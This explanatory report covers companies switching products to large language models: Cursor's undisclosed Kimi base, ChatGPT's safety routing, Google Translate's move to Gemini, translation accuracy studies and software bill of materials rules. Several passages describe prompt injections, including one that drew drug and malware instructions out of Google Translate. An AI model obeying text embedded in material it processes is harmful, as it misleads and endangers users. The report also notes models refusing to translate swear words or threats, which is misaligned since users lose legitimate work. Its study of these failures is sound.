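# Telling Users That an Existing Product Now Runs on a Large Language Model

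## What a backend switch is and how switches have come to light

A software product's backend is the part that does the work behind the interface users see. On a translation website, the text box and language menu belong to the interface, and the backend translates the text. A backend switch happens when a company replaces the component that produces the product's output but keeps the product's name, interface and advertised purpose.

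Many recent switches bring in a large language model (LLM), a model that learns to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. This training lets an LLM attempt many tasks stated in words, such as translating, summarising and writing code. Companies build the same general-purpose model into many different products, where it often replaces a task-specific model that learnt one job, such as translating sentences or flagging spam.

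The provider is the company that offers the product under its own name and decides what runs inside it. The model supplier makes the general-purpose model or rents it to the provider. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Downstream users are all the people and organisations that rely on the product. They are either business customers, who build the product into their own work, or end users, who read its output or act on it. A hospital and its patient may depend on the same translation tool, but probably only the hospital has a contract with the provider.

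A provider that switches backends has to decide what to tell these people, who may want to judge whether it told them enough. Several sets of rules apply to parts of that decision, including those on listing software components, changing medical devices and AI transparency, but none is mainly about backend switches.

### Kinds of switch

The old and new components differ most when an LLM replaces a task-specific model, as when Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models. The old model could only translate, while the new one can also do many other things, including some that are unwanted in a translator.

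Chatbot companies also replace one LLM with another several times a year. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026), and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the May change and said that paying users who preferred the older GPT-5.3 Instant could keep it for three months.

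A provider can also run several models and send each request to one of them. This is called routing, and it means the model may change from one message to the next. Some routing is used to manage load. When paying ChatGPT users reach the usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI leaves out of the model menu.

A backend switch can also replace people with a model, as when an LLM starts writing the support chat replies that employees used to write. A customer who remembers those employees has some reason to think that a person is still reading.

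Changed settings on the same model are a borderline kind. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the models themselves:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
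- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, and the tool carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with each request, to cap the length of replies. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop with that line in place, and Anthropic took it out on 20 April.

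The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the models "were not to blame"; the fault lay in the software around them. These changes count as three backend switches in six weeks if the component is everything that shapes the output, but as none if it is only the model. Users had little reason to care about the distinction, since the output got worse either way. But a provider that had to announce every edited line of a prompt would overwhelm its users with notices, so there is a good reason to leave settings out of the main definition.

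Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could confirm them, because neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced them at first. Anthropic had explained the effort change in a dialog inside the product, but its account mentions no such notice for the other two changes. The dialog did not prevent complaints, and even after the company made the effort setting more visible, most users stayed on medium.

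### Degrees of silence

A provider can say nothing at all about a switch, in which case people learn of it from outsiders or never.

A company can announce the switch only in a blog post or a release note. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically using a more powerful reasoning model for harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. The company recorded the change publicly in ChatGPT's release notes, but users would have had to look for it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that journalists at Wired spotted it there.

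The provider can disclose the switch only in contract documents, typically by rewording a service description or by adding the model supplier to its list of subprocessors, the other companies to which it passes personal data. Or it can state the change in the product, where people see the output, as Anthropic did with its dialog about reasoning effort.

These are only roughly in order from least to most open. A new entry in a subprocessor list may be more likely than any blog post to reach a hospital's data protection officer, yet still reach none of the patients. A provider can also disclose one fact about a switch and withhold another, as Cursor did when it publicized a new model without saying where it came from.

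### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a programming tool made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere, gives users a choice of other companies' models alongside its own line, Composer. The company released Composer 2 on Thursday 19 March 2026, as Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) had reported it would. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the gain in quality to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on more data, so an attentive reader could have asked whose model Cursor had started with, which the post did not disclose.

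A developer who goes by Fynn found one the same day. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a small server set up to inspect traffic and found the model's identifier, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast, in one of them. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Fynn's post on X, which included the advice to "at least rename the model ID", drew 2.6 million views.

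On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, which he said accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, wrote, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces Fynn's post, dated 19 March. Later accounts date the discovery to 20 or 21 March, when the company replied and follow-up coverage appeared.

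Sources also disagree about who made the discovery. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model themselves. Both accounts are probably right, since KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, publicly challenged Cursor later on 19 March, after Fynn's post. By the next day, Moonshot's official account had instead congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

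It is less clear whether Cursor also broke Moonshot's licence. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause from the Kimi K2.5 licence and asked why the company had not followed it. Apart from the model's name, the clause matches the one in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for the earlier Kimi K2. It requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name on the user interface. Accounts of the threshold vary, but under the licence text either figure is enough, and revenue is counted monthly. Çelebi reports annualised revenue of over 2 billion dollars for Cursor, or more than 160 million a month, about eight times the limit.

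On those numbers the duty applied, unless the partnership with Fireworks had terms that replaced it. Robinson said that Cursor was following the licence, and Moonshot, the one party entitled to complain, called the use authorised. VentureBeat says only that Cursor "may not originally have been meeting" the attribution requirement, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim. The clause requires the name to appear in the product itself, so a model supplier's licence can require a provider to be more open with end users than it would have chosen to be.

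Robinson's figure is fair evidence against the charge that Composer 2 was merely Kimi under another name, since by that count Cursor's own training made up three quarters of the work. The omission could still matter to a business customer that has to account for the origin of its software. Such a customer may have rules about suppliers from particular countries or about the security review of each component, and those rules would apply even if Kimi accounted for only a quarter of the work.

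Cursor's research team did name the base that same month in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), explaining that it had chosen Kimi K2.5 after internal tests of coding knowledge and related skills. In April, the launch post linked to the report but still did not mention Kimi. The company kept its promise to do better with its next model, Composer 2.5, released on 18 May (*Model Drop*, 2026). Cursor's announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, includes "Built on Kimi K2.5" as a bullet point, just below an offer of extra usage.

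### ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

OpenAI, by contrast, had announced its switch in advance and got into trouble anyway. It wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

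The dispute began at the end of the month. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September, when a post on X presented technical data from ChatGPT showing that some prompts went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. Paying subscribers were the angriest. Many had deliberately picked GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One subscriber called the menu of models "basically UI theater".

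Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system, which might switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the switch was temporary and worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

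The Decoder read this as extending the September plan from acute distress to anything emotional. That is a little unfair to the original post, which gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation, though a reader would have pictured people in crisis. Lex's tests suggest that the system also rerouted harmless personal remarks and questions about the model's own persona. Turley confirmed the routing but didn't say how often it happened. It is less certain how broadly it was triggered, because that evidence comes from one user's self-published analysis.

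The remaining complaint is about when and where OpenAI told users. It had described the plan in a blog post more than three weeks earlier, but when the routing began, it showed no notice in the conversation. Users had no reason to ask about a switch unless they already suspected one. The safety reason for the routing may well be sound, but it does not obviously require switching models without telling users, although a notice shown to a distressed user mid-conversation would need careful wording.

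Something similar happened a few months later with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber noticed that the tool was slower and felt different, turned on its logs and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. In a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber suggested that OpenAI's checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity might be the cause. This is plausible, because OpenAI said in a statement quoted in a thread on its community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was rerouting some users because of these checks and still planned to add notifications.

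At Cursor, in ChatGPT and in Codex, someone outside the company read a model's name in technical data that the provider had left exposed. Providers can block such access. Fynn noted that this kind of interception was already blocked for Composer 1.5, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The known cases therefore lean towards products whose users are programmers and whose makers were careless with a label, and we can't tell from them how many other switches have gone unnoticed. Statistical tests on a product's output can sometimes detect a switch without any label, but they take more work than reading a log.

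### An invented translation service

An ordinary web product looks different from a programming tool, and a fictional example illustrates the decisions its provider faces. A company runs a website that translates text for 2 million users and 300 business customers. Until now, the website has used a task-specific neural translation model that the company trained and controlled. The company replaces it with a general-purpose model rented from another company. The service's name, web page and promise of translation stay the same.

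Some of the business customers are clinics that use the service to translate discharge instructions, which tell patients which medicines to take at home and when to come back. A wrong word can do more harm in these documents. The patients are the people most exposed to an error, but they have never dealt with the provider and may not know its service exists. The 300 business customers have contracts, and some will have tested the old model before relying on it. Most of the 2 million other users have done no more than accept terms of use.

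Renting the model matters as much as changing it. The provider now sends users' text, including any patient details a clinic pastes in, to another company. That company can update or retire its model on its own schedule, so the provider may face another switch that it did not choose. The provider's servers, not the user's browser, send the requests to the model supplier, so customers never see a model identifier and nobody will discover this switch the way Fynn found Kimi. So far the provider has told none of its customers.

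## What changes for users when an LLM replaces the earlier component

Replacing a task-specific translation model with an LLM usually gives users better translations, but it also introduces errors that are harder to spot and a few failures that the old software could hardly produce. Most of the evidence comes from translation, where researchers have compared the two kinds of system for years, and some comes from transcription.

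### Accuracy

Accuracy is the clearest improvement. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems tested for a yearly machine translation conference. The organisers picked difficult news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts, added some fiction, and had people mark errors in the translations for 16 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM from Google, finished in the top group for 14 of the pairs, and in 10 of those its translations did at least as well as a human translator's.

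The table gives average human ratings, from 0 to 100, for translation from English into five languages. ONLINE-B is a commercial translation service whose name and inner workings the organisers did not publish. NLLB is an open model made only for translation. Different people rated different languages, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | ONLINE-B | NLLB | Human translator |
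|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 67.2 | 75.6 | 92.6 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 60.2 | not rated | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 24.1 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 | not rated | 89.2 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 88.7 |

In every row, an LLM scored higher than the commercial service, ONLINE-B, but Claude 4 scored lower than ONLINE-B in Estonian, Icelandic and, very slightly, Serbian. NLLB was far behind in Icelandic but beat ONLINE-B in Bhojpuri. So a provider can't tell from a model's general reputation whether it will improve translation for the languages its customers use. ONLINE-B is also only a rough stand-in for the older technology, because it may itself have contained an LLM by 2025.

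Studies of medical text mostly agree, though they are small. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) translated four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, using the versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate available in September 2024, before Google's switch. Professional medical translators, who did not know which tool had produced which text, gave ChatGPT-4 an average score of 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. ChatGPT-4 beat Google Translate by a statistically significant margin only in Albanian. The translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate and none in ChatGPT-4's. ChatGPT-4's result is encouraging for LLMs, but Copilot also runs on one, and twelve translations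 per tool are too few to rule out harmful errors.

*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of Japanese translations of 40 exchanges from transcripts of 20 consultations at a Taiwanese hospital. The median was 5 out of 5 for ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and 2 for Google Translate as it was between April and September 2025. The design favours ChatGPT. An investigator chose the 40 exchanges from 2,450 after seeing the outputs, leaving out any that all three tools had translated identically. ChatGPT alone also received a prompt that identified the speakers and the type of clinic, though this is partly a fair advantage, because a task-specific translator can't use one.

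An LLM may not improve translation in every language. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which both ChatGPT and Google Translate performed about as well as professionals on discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole. A clinic with Haitian patients would learn little from an announcement that translations had improved on average.

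### Errors that read well

Older neural translators often failed in ways any reader could see, by repeating one word dozens of times or producing gibberish. When an LLM fails, it tends to write fluent sentences with the wrong content. Both kinds of model produce a translation piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit the source and the words already written. But an LLM has learnt from so much ordinary text that it may choose a likely next word with no basis in the source. Researchers call the result a hallucination or a confabulation.

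*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives examples from Language Weaver, the commercial translation vendor where both authors work. In one, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea, although the English sentence had not named a country. The guess may well have been right. In another, the Italian translation added that a terrace's view of the sea was breathtaking.

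Software has trouble catching such small additions. Human translators found added content in 22 of 197 English-to-Italian translations that LLMs had produced in 2023. The company's quality-scoring model caught 18% of the 22. A second program, which looked for Italian words with no counterpart in the English, caught 77% but raised more than three false alarms for each correct one. All 197 translations had drawn comments from translators, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often additions occur in ordinary use. Some comments concerned omissions, which a reader can't notice without the original.

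Some additions to a translation help the reader. Newer LLMs spelt out "NSW" as New South Wales for Italian readers and turned "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, into its Italian equivalent, as good human translators do. A clinic might still prefer a translation that sticks to the text, since a model that expands an ambiguous medical abbreviation can pick the wrong meaning.

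The output can also be fluent but in the wrong language. Kocmi and colleagues describe this as particularly common with LLMs, and found that systems asked for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, often produced Swahili. In less widely used languages, a model may also invent words. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines words that LLMs made up while translating into Irish.

Outright fabrication seems to be rare in LLM translation. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its researchers had to translate huge amounts of text to collect enough natural examples. Further training on a set of such examples cut the fabrication rate by 96% on average. A provider that rents its model can do this only if the supplier allows further training.

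*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested four existing LLM-based systems for automatic speech recognition (ASR). Each invented content in about 0.014% of English samples, and the identical rates probably mean that each failed on a single sample. When speakers mixed languages, the rate rose to between 0.3% and 0.4%, or roughly one sample in 300, so a busy clinic with bilingual patients would probably encounter invented content before long.

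The older component isn't always safer, however. *Smooth Operators* (2025) compared an LLM-based method for transcribing speech with all its hesitations to one based on Whisper, a dedicated speech recognition model prone to inventing text. The LLM-based method did better on every measure, and the researchers saw no invented content in its transcripts of the test set.

### Text that the model obeys

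An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. In a translation product, the provider's software typically combines an instruction to translate with the user's text for each request and sends both to the model, which cannot reliably distinguish between them. If the user's text contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Text that a model follows in this way is a prompt injection, even if nobody intended it as one. A task-specific translator can mistranslate an instruction, but it has not been trained to follow one.

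An LLM used for translation or transcription can accidentally do something else with its input. *IndicIFEval* (2026) reports that when requests were translated into Indian languages to build a test, the translation model could carry out a request instead, for instance by writing a summary in the target language when the request called for one. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) documents a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, that replied to the source text, elaborated on its topic or continued it. Strengthening a single internal feature made the model translate again, which suggests that it was able to translate the text but had started on the wrong task. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes transcription systems that obey a spoken "please translate" instead of writing it down.

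An attacker can exploit the weakness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, distinguish a direct injection, which the user types, from an indirect one, which a third party plants in material the model will read. The Google DeepMind researchers accept that current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data. They also found that models better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, so a more capable model may not be a safer replacement. Training on examples of attacks helped, but they do not consider it enough by itself.

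In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) measured how well different translators resisted these attacks. They gave questions to the systems in the 2024 WMT competition, first plainly and then with five kinds of injected instruction. On the simplest injection, general-purpose LLMs answered the question 46% of the time, LLMs with extra training in translation 26%, and commercial online translators 14%. On a more elaborate one, the rates were closer, at 39% for general-purpose LLMs and 32% for the commercial services.

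An LLM judged the outputs, and it labelled 6% to 7% of them as answers even when the input contained no injection, so a few points of each figure may be the judge's mistakes. The general-purpose models in the test, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also long out of date. The ranking may still hold even if the percentages don't, since extra training on translation plausibly makes a model less likely to perform other tasks.

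### The Google Translate case

Google announced Google Translate's switch to Gemini on 12 December 2025. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) promised more natural and accurate text translations, especially of idioms and slang. Translate would convey the meaning of a phrase such as "stealing my thunder" instead of translating it literally. The change began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German. It applied to the website and to the Android and iPhone apps.

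Yao, a Google vice president, based the claim of leading quality on the WMT25 results. Gemini 2.5 Pro led those results, but the announcement does not name the model Translate uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in the competition with its reasoning mode on, and translating the main test set cost about $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1. A free service with Google's traffic might well use something cheaper, in which case the WMT25 scores would not reflect the quality of its users' translations. The announcement also describes only improvements, with no mention of new kinds of error.

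Within two months of Google Translate's switch to Gemini, users found that they could make it follow instructions included in the text they entered. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* credits a Tumblr user with the discovery. The user entered a question in a foreign language along with a line in English addressed to the translator, and Google Translate answered the question. An X user known as Pliny the Liberator then used the same technique to obtain instructions for making drugs and malware.

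Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* cites an informal technical investigation as evidence. The investigator repeated the Tumblr user's tests on 7 February 2026, using Firefox on a Windows computer, logged in to a Google account, with the connection routed through Chicago. All of them worked except a question about Google's founders, which the system refused to answer. It answered a question about whether it was conscious only about half the time.

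These tests cover one day and one apparent location. Of the other people who tried soon afterwards, some saw the behaviour in a desktop browser but not on a phone, and others could not reproduce it. Google may have been serving different models to different users, or may already have begun to change something. In the tests, the system's output also identified it as a large language model trained by Google. That fits the announcement, but a model's answers about its own identity are weak evidence. The Decoder likewise gives no weight to an answer that named Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reports that the exact model is not public.

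According to Android Central, the weakness affected only the new Advanced mode, mostly with languages such as Chinese and Japanese. The article advised people who needed predictable translations to use the older Classic mode until Google fixed the problem. Google had not commented. Chao and colleagues note that Google Translate had relied mainly on neural translation since 2016, so the older system was a neural network too. The trouble therefore seems to have come with the general-purpose model rather than neural translation in general.

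The bug could harm people who translate text from strangers in languages they can't read. The sender of a contract, for example, could hide a line in it that changes how a clause is translated, and the recipient would have no reason to suspect it. Android Central saw no real harm in the bug, which is fair for people who tricked their own translator for fun. A translator also can't forward anyone's email, which is the kind of attack that most worries Shi and colleagues. By 10 February the website described its Advanced mode as built with Gemini, so an attentive user could know which family of models it used, but would have no warning that hidden text could alter a translation.

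### Refusals and biases

Suppliers train general-purpose models to refuse some requests, and this can lead the models to refuse some translations too. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) compared three LLMs on social media posts and similar text. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to translate some content that it classed as offensive, hateful or explicit. Tower-7B, built on an earlier LLaMA model and tuned for translation, did not refuse, but it largely ignored instructions about style, which gave users less control over the output.

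Vasileva and Sim found that a model refused to translate a complaint about a file that would not open because the complaint contained a swear word, and offered to help with a politer version instead. Other refusals in their data involved threats and copyrighted text. Someone who has received a threatening letter needs an accurate translation of the threat, and the old model would at least have attempted one. Clinics also have to write about drugs, sex and violence, but none of these studies tested medical text for refusals.

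Bias is a problem the old model had as well. In one test described by Kocmi and colleagues, systems translated 1,000 first-person English product reviews into Russian and Serbian, where grammar often forces a translator to choose the writer's gender. Most systems chose masculine forms more often. Seven systems in each language were roughly balanced overall, but even these assigned gender differently depending on the product. Switching to an LLM may therefore make gender choices more balanced overall but still leave a stereotype in a particular kind of text.

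### Variation, later updates and where the text goes

At each step an LLM calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and it often picks at random among the more likely ones. The same sentence can therefore get a good translation one day and a bad one the next. Task-specific translation systems usually look for the highest-scoring translation, which gives the same result until someone changes the model. Providers can turn off most of the randomness, as the WMT25 organisers did by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero. Some variation may remain on a rented model, because the supplier controls the computers that run it.

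Variation in the output is mostly harmless for a casual user, who may even get a better wording on a second try. A business customer that approved the service after testing each sentence once has less evidence of how it will perform. The provider's support staff may also be unable to reproduce an error that a clinic reports.

The supplier can change the model later, too. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found that performance on some tasks had changed a great deal. A customer can reduce the problem by choosing a dated version, if the supplier offers one, because it stays the same until the supplier withdraws it. Miceli-Barone and Sun could state that they used the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024, while Wu and colleagues could give only the month in which they used the public tools. The next version may well be better,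 but the provider's tests of the old one will not apply to it.

When a provider passes users' text to a model supplier, the contract between the two companies governs how long the supplier keeps the text and who may read it. Data protection law also imposes duties on that transfer. Chao and colleagues removed names and identification numbers from their transcripts before translating them, but a nurse discharging a patient is unlikely to have time to do that. Switching to an LLM doesn't have to involve sending text to another company, though. Google makes both Translate and Gemini, and a provider can run an open model on its own machines.

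### A test on 1,000 sentences

The invented translation service can measure some of these changes before it switches. Suppose it runs both models on the same 1,000 sentences from typical customer documents, and bilingual reviewers count the serious failures. These numbers are also invented.

| Failure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mistranslation | 30 | 12 |
| Invented content | 0 | 5 |
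| Answer in place of a translation | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 21 |

Serious mistranslations fall by 60% and total failures by 30%, but nine of the remaining 21 failures are of a kind that users have never had to look for. In five of them, the model invents content. It might add an instruction to take a tablet with food, which the doctor never wrote. In the other four, the model answers the text instead of translating it. If a discharge sheet has the heading "When should I come back?", the model might give its own medical advice.

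Users who never check translations get the full benefit, with 21 failures instead of 30. The benefit is less certain for a clinic that does check. Suppose a bilingual nurse reviews every translation and catches two thirds of the old model's serious mistranslations, so 10 of the 30 reach patients. With the new model, nine of the 21 failures are new. If the nurse still catches two thirds of the other 12, 4 of those reach patients, plus however many of the nine the nurse misses. If the nurse misses more than six, patients receive more errors than before.

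The same arithmetic works for any catch rate. The old model produces 18 more mistranslations than the new one, and the new model produces nine failures of new kinds. The switch therefore leaves more errors in checked text whenever reviewers miss the new failures at more than twice the rate at which they miss mistranslations. That could easily happen if the nurse reads only the translation, since a fluent extra instruction looks like the real ones. A nurse who knows about the problem can count the instructions in the original and the translation, which takes seconds.

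The gap between the totals is weak evidence of a real difference. If the two models failed on entirely different sentences, chance would produce a gap of nine or more about one time in four. The fall in mistranslations is much less likely to be due to chance. Five inventions in 1,000 sentences are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 12 per 1,000, and the count also depends on whether reviewers include every added adjective.

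A single run on ordinary sentences also can't show how much the output varies or how the model responds to a deliberate prompt injection. To test both, the provider would have to run each sentence several times and add documents containing questions and instructions. It would also have to repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changed the model.

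## Recording the new model: lessons from software bills of materials

A provider that switches backends needs a record of what it removed and added. Software makers already have a common format for such records, the software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their makers and versions.

Most software contains components written by other people, and these often contain further components. When someone finds a security flaw in one, every organisation that uses it has to find out whether it is exposed. In 2024 an engineer discovered that two versions of XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, contained a hidden backdoor. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) counts this among the most insidious attacks of its kind in recent years. A hospital with software bills of materials (SBOMs) for all its software could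 have searched them for those two versions in minutes. Without SBOMs, it would have had to ask each software vendor and wait for answers.

An empty search result is also useful if the lists are complete. The current US guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), aims to let organisations conclude that a newly reported flaw in a component does not harm them if the component is absent from their lists. The same search would work for AI models. If a model supplier reported a data breach, a hospital could look up which of its products send text to that company, provided that the products' makers had recorded their backend switches.

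### US requirements since 2021

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces US SBOM policy to Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. The order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to define the minimum contents of an SBOM. The agency's list, published in July 2021, had seven data fields: the supplier, name, version and other identifiers of each component, how the components depend on each other, who wrote the SBOM, and when. The Office of Management and Budget then told federal agencies to collect security attestations from their software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs.

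In January 2026, the Office's director withdrew both earlier memos and called the processes they had imposed "unproven and burdensome" (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). The 2021 order remains in effect, but an SBOM is now an optional contract term for most federal purchases. An agency may still require a supplier by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the contract should specify an SBOM of the software running in production.

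US law is stricter in a few industries. Since March 2023, a statute has required companies seeking approval for certain connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and the agency may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement to file SBOMs for connected cars, but dropped it after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Carmakers must instead certify that they have checked their suppliers, and they must keep evidence, which can be an SBOM, in case the department requests it. Neither rule would normally cover a translation website, even one that clinics use.

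CISA meanwhile revised the list, publishing a draft in August 2025 and the final version on 29 July 2026, together with two other US agencies and partners from 13 other countries. The new version adds ten data fields, such as each component's licence. CISA presents it as refining how organisations should produce and request SBOMs, and it creates no new legal requirements.

### The European duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for "products with digital elements", which include hardware and software. The Act, as quoted on the reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, requires the SBOM to be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and to cover at least the "top-level dependencies", the components that the product uses directly. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of the Act's obligations apply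 from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the SBOM, but market surveillance authorities can see it if they give reasons for the request. According to an annex reproduced by Springlex, a website of EU legislation, the manufacturer decides whether users can see it too, and if so must tell them where to find it. A European clinic could therefore buy a product that must have an SBOM and still have no right under the Act to read it.

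Many web products fall outside the Act. According to Orrick's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, which is not legally binding, software is covered only if users receive it to run themselves, for instance as a download. Software that runs on the provider's servers and that users access remotely is regularly out of scope. An exception applies to remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed. The Act's example is a phone app that relies on its manufacturer's own online service. The Act excludes cloud services that others design and develop outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

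The invented translation website is therefore probably out of scope. If the provider also sold a translation app, the app and the servers behind it would probably be in scope, and so would the old model, which the provider built for them. The rented model may count as an outside cloud service, because its supplier designed it for the general market. If so, the Act would no longer cover the component that does the translating after the switch, although the app itself would still need an SBOM. The provider would also have to update the app's technical documentation, which includes the SBOM, after every change, however small.

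### The 2026 rules that matter for a switch

In its guidance, CISA asks software makers to issue a new SBOM with each version or update, even if the only change is a newer version of one component. Makers therefore don't have to decide whether a change is big enough to mention. A release that replaces the translation service's model needs a new SBOM, and so does a release that only fixes a button. If the maker later learns more about a component or finds a mistake, it should issue a revised SBOM.

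An SBOM should also cover all components, including those inside other components. The 2021 version called for only the top level, as the European Act still does. CISA counts AI systems and online services as possible components, so a provider that lists an in-house "translation engine" but omits the rented model inside it doesn't meet the guidance.

When information is missing, the author of the SBOM should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The 2021 version did not clearly distinguish the two. A provider can still keep its model supplier's name secret, but it has to mark the name as withheld, so customers can ask about it. CISA adds that organisations may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

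The guidance also replaces the "supplier" field with "component producer", the organisation that created the component, because people disagreed about whether a distributor counted as a supplier. In the Cursor case, either Moonshot, which made the model, or Fireworks AI, which hosted it, could have counted as the supplier.

### The G7 elements for AI

The general SBOM fields were designed for ordinary software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, published a list for AI systems, to be used alongside the general one. It has 50 elements in seven groups, covering topics such as models, datasets, infrastructure and security. In its 13 May announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI said it expects the list to change as the technology does.

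Only some of the elements matter much for a backend switch. The basic ones are the model's name, version and producer. The working group allows several producers for one model, since one company may do the initial training and another the fine-tuning. The model's description should include its lineage, meaning the earlier model it was built from, and its known weaknesses. A full entry for Cursor's Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 as its base model on launch day.

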